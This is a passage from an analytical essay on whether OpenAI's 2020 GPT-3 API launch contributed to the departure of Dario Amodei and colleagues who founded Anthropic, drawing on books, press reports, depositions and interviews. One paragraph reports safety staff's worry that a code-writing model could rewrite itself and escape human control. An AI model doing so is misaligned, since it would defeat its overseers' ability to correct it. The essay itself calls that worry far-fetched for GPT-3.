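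In the same post, OpenAI announced changes meant to integrate research, product and safety. Murati became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, partly in recognition of how she had led the API's rollout. Altman said making AI safer was a priority for the whole company and "a key part of Mira's new role". Murati described a plan to put models into existing and new products, which would give OpenAI experience with safe deployment. The company would also continue some research "independent of our immediate product goals".

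The new arrangement could have strengthened safety work by making an executive in charge of products also answer for their risks, or weakened it because that executive would be under pressure to release them. Until then, OpenAI had a separate vice president for safety and policy, and it did not name a successor in the announcement.

Murati's promotion is some of the best evidence that the API had changed how OpenAI organised its safety work by the end of 2020. The executive who had launched the first product was now also responsible for safety, and she described products as a way to learn about safety. But OpenAI also had to reorganise because several leaders were leaving, so the API may not have been the only cause.

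### Objections to releasing the API

*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), traces the split to a disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his apparent habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as dangerous and immoral. He might have tolerated both in another executive or at another kind of company.

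The safety staff also objected to the API because GPT-3 was unusually good at writing code. They worried that a program with this ability could rewrite its own code and escape human control, according to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*. OpenAI released the API anyway. The safety staff kept asking for tighter control of the product, but the company largely overruled them.

The fear was far-fetched for GPT-3. The API returned text when a developer asked for code, and the model could not change its own parameters on OpenAI's servers. It makes more sense as a worry about later models and the habits OpenAI was forming. The fear also had little to do with the risks OpenAI tried to control in 2020. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether strangers could use an application to produce spam or abuse, and learning that they couldn't would not have reassured someone who feared the model itself.

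In 2021 OpenAI turned code generation, the ability that had worried the safety staff, into a product called Codex. According to Hao, code generation, scaling laws and RLHF had all begun as safety projects at OpenAI. Some safety staff were therefore objecting to the sale of something their own group had helped create.

It is unclear what the safety staff asked for after the launch. SuperSummary wrongly calls Amodei the head of safety, so its details are not fully reliable. If OpenAI overruled most of the staff's requests, the production review may have been among those it accepted. Some of the API's strictest critics would then have contributed to its safeguards. The staff may also have wanted something much stricter, such as no commercial release.

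Hao also reports a complaint about how OpenAI made the decision. Several people, including Amodei, told individual board members that Altman had settled both the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's deployment in advance, while letting dissenters believe they could still change the outcome. The Amodeis described this to people around them as "gaslighting". The API was an example of the behaviour they objected to, but they could have made the same complaint about a decision unrelated to products.

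### The memo on "market" companies

The best evidence that OpenAI's commercial direction mattered to Amodei is a long memo he wrote in his final weeks at the company. According to the article in To Vima, the memo divided AI companies into two types. "Market" companies such as OpenAI hoped to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

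Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay, as with flood defences. Businesses tend to supply too few public goods because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. If Amodei meant the term in this sense, he was arguing that customers would never pay for enough safety research, which is almost the opposite of the idea that demand for products drives safety work.

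Amodei's mix included a quarter for the market, so he was not proposing a company without products. The article does not say whether the percentages refer to staff, money or something else. If they refer to staff, OpenAI would have met his standard easily, since the applied team made up only about 17% of the company by Adler's figures. That figure understates OpenAI's commercial work, because many of the other staff were building the models that the applied team sold. Still, it suggests that Amodei objected more to the company's direction than to how much of it already worked on products.

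The memo's date affects how much weight it deserves. Big Technology (2025), in a profile of Amodei based on more than two dozen interviews, does not date the memo but mentions it while describing his rise at OpenAI, before discussing GPT-3. If he wrote it before the API launch, he already had a settled objection to market companies. But the *Journal* reported that he wrote it in his last weeks at OpenAI. By then he had probably decided to leave, and the memo may partly justify a decision he had made for other reasons.

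### Quarrels from before the API

Amodei had been falling out with OpenAI's other leaders for years by then. The To Vima article begins in 2016, at a shared house in San Francisco where he lived with Daniela. There, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress.

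In 2017 OpenAI dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, after Elon Musk asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, to list what each employee had contributed. Amodei was horrified. Later that year, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason and considered resigning.

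That dispute is the closest thing to an early disagreement about products, but it took place more than two and a half years before the API launch, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Amodei objected mainly to the proposed buyers.

Most of the later quarrels were about authority and credit. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei also refused to let Brockman work on the language models. Daniela, who was helping to lead that project, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. Amodei was angry when he discovered that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without telling him.

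Altman promoted Dario Amodei to vice president of research in late 2019 and told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

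By March 2020, three months before the launch, relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way. Some of this may have been a dispute about safety, because managers can disagree about whether a check is prudent or obstructive, but the article does not describe the processes.

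The *Journal*'s reporters relied on current and former employees of two rival companies and on people close to their leaders. Some of these sources had reason to make the split look principled, and others had reason to make it look petty. But their stories embarrass both sides, so it is less likely that either side shaped the whole account.

### Sutskever's deposition

Sutskever described some of the same conflicts in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025. The lawyers asked him about a 52-page memo he had sent to three of OpenAI's directors in 2023, before the board briefly fired Altman. In it, he accused Altman of lying to executives and setting them against one another. His examples included "Daniela versus Mira" and Dario's conflict with Brockman and Sutskever himself. According to the memo, Dario had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman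 had not taken a firm position.

Sutskever testified that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. His testimony supports Amodei's complaint that Altman was not straightforward with people. It also supports colleagues who told Big Technology that they saw Amodei's focus on safety as a way to control the company.

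Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he and Amodei had led OpenAI's research together and he would have lost authority if Amodei had got what he wanted. He admitted that he did not know the conditions precisely, and his information about Daniela came from Murati. In the published parts of the deposition, he did not connect either conflict with the API.

The deposition also described merger talks between the two companies in November 2023, during the few days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Both Amodeis joined a call about it. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

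OpenAI was far more commercial by then than in 2020, and ChatGPT was almost a year old. If its former executives had left mainly because of its products, they should have found the company less attractive than before. The change of leadership seems to have mattered more to them. They may also have planned to change how OpenAI released its products, which they could have done only by running the company.

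### Amodei's own explanations

Amodei has stressed different things at different times. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes him in March 2022 as saying that his group at OpenAI had been trying to make a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that scaling would not give a model good values, so separate safety work was needed. He added that they trusted one another and wanted to work together. He did not criticise Altman or mention the API.

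In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because they opposed commercialisation. A year later, he was much more critical of OpenAI's leadership, telling Big Technology that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone working for a dishonest leader was "just contributing to something bad". He also said that although he had directed much of OpenAI's research, other people decided when to release models, how to deploy them and whom to hire.

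Amodei may have become franker as the rivalry grew, or the rivalry may have changed how he remembers the split. Either way, his explanations suit his company. According to the article in To Vima, people inside Anthropic describe a strategy of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and a story about founders who left over safety and honesty supports that strategy. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so its chief executive is unlikely to want to say that he resigned in protest at another company doing the same.

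Adler's understanding is similar, though he got it second-hand and warned listeners to take it "with a grain of salt". He thought the leavers believed OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 too early, before it could govern how people used it and before anyone had thought through questions such as AI companionship. He did not think they opposed commercialisation itself. Adler never joined Anthropic, and the gaps he found in the safeguards when he arrived at OpenAI suggest that the leavers had a good case, at least about the safeguards.

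### Did the API cause the departures?

The API launched six months before Amodei left, and it went against a position he had held since 2019. Hao writes that after GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He thought that if OpenAI got far enough ahead, it would have time to make a powerful model safe before competitors caught up. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once.

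OpenAI followed the first half of this plan and dropped the second. It began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper, and other labs became interested in building their own large language models. This is the strongest reason to think that the API contributed to the split, because Amodei had accepted the risk of building GPT-3 on the assumption that OpenAI would be slow to release it.

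Yet Amodei's plan also made a product more likely. Microsoft supplied the supercomputer as part of its investment. To help secure that investment, OpenAI researchers had flown to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2. A lab that needed that much money would eventually have to offer its investor something in return. Amodei wanted a model that only a very large investor could pay for, but he didn't want the pressure to sell it that such an investor would probably bring.

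In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him not to leave. Amodei replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Neither condition, as the *Journal* reported them, would have closed the API or delayed the next release. But reporting to the board would have given him more influence over such decisions, so his demand for power could also have been motivated by safety.

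The group also had a reason to leave in 2020 that did not depend on the API. Their research on scaling laws suggested that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so a new company would find it harder to catch up each year. "We're on a clock," one of them told Hao. GPT-3's technical success made this argument more convincing.

The API was therefore probably one of several causes. Amodei was already in a long quarrel about authority when he lost the important decision about the API. He might well have left even without that loss, since he and the other executives could barely work together by March 2020. But if they had not had those earlier conflicts, he might have stayed to argue for better safeguards, which seemed to be the kind of work Adler's job was meant for.

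Anthropic's later history rules out one version of the commercial explanation, that the founders objected in principle to selling access to a model. When the company announced its first large investment, in May 2021, it said it wanted to make research advances and then "deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". By 2025 it earned most of its revenue through an API, and its annualised revenue was nearly $4.5 billion that July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

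Anthropic's later decision to sell Claude does not rule out that its founders objected to OpenAI's timing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what people could already use. Hao concludes that over time Anthropic differed from OpenAI in style but not in substance. But the founders may have changed their minds as their costs rose, in which case Anthropic's behaviour in 2025 is a poor guide to what they believed in 2020.

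### Were products displacing safety work?

The departures are weaker evidence for this claim. OpenAI could overrule safety staff about a release without taking away their researchers or money, and none of these accounts describes it taking away either in 2020. OpenAI did give between 50% and 60% of its computing power to GPT-3, a project Amodei led. He saw scaling as part of safety because he wanted a model capable enough to hold a serious conversation about human values, but the project still left less computing power for other work.

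Clark told Big Technology that he and his colleagues spent half their time trying to convince other people of their views and the other half working. If that is roughly right, arguments with OpenAI's leaders took more of the group's time than the API did. Some of those arguments were about the product, but Clark did not say how many.

### OpenAI's safety staff afterwards

If about 13 people left in the first wave, OpenAI lost roughly 7% of its staff. That figure understates the damage, because the group included two vice presidents, the policy director and, by Adler's count, two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors. Other staff then followed. The alignment team also lost Christiano, the researcher who had led its work on human feedback.

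The company's leaders responded by trying to persuade everyone else to stay. Adler recalled that they discussed how to remain true to the mission. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, concluded that reaffirming the nonprofit's role had been central to holding the company together. This suggests that pressure for safety work came from employees as well as from customers, investors and the demands of running a service. Once Anthropic existed, employees who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety could build large models there instead, so OpenAI had a reason to keep them satisfied.

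In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that people from the growing AI safety community "restocked" OpenAI's safety group in 2021, while others joined Anthropic. Much of that growth came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Donors connected with the movement helped raise funding for AI safety research above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than double the annual average of the previous seven years. People on the community's online forums also encouraged one another to take jobs at the leading labs, particularly those that seemed to need more watchdogs.

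Philanthropists paid for much of the field's growth, and many of the people who entered it were worried about human extinction, so these recruits were not product-driven in any ordinary sense. The API may still have helped indirectly. Hao attributes part of the new urgency to the large improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and most people outside OpenAI learned about GPT-3 from what the API's early users did with it.

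Alignment research seems to have continued while people were leaving, since OpenAI began testing InstructGPT in the API during that time. Jan Leike, who had been at DeepMind when he and Christiano published their 2017 paper, was helping to lead the alignment team by March 2022. Deployment safety was growing too, and OpenAI had decided to hire Adler before it announced the split.

Hao does not say how many people were recruited, so it is unclear whether the safety group returned to its former size. The group's influence would have been harder to restore. Before the split, Amodei had led research and argued for delaying releases, and Daniela had run safety and policy as a vice president. The researchers who arrived in 2021 joined a company where the senior executive responsible for both research and safety had become known for launching the API.
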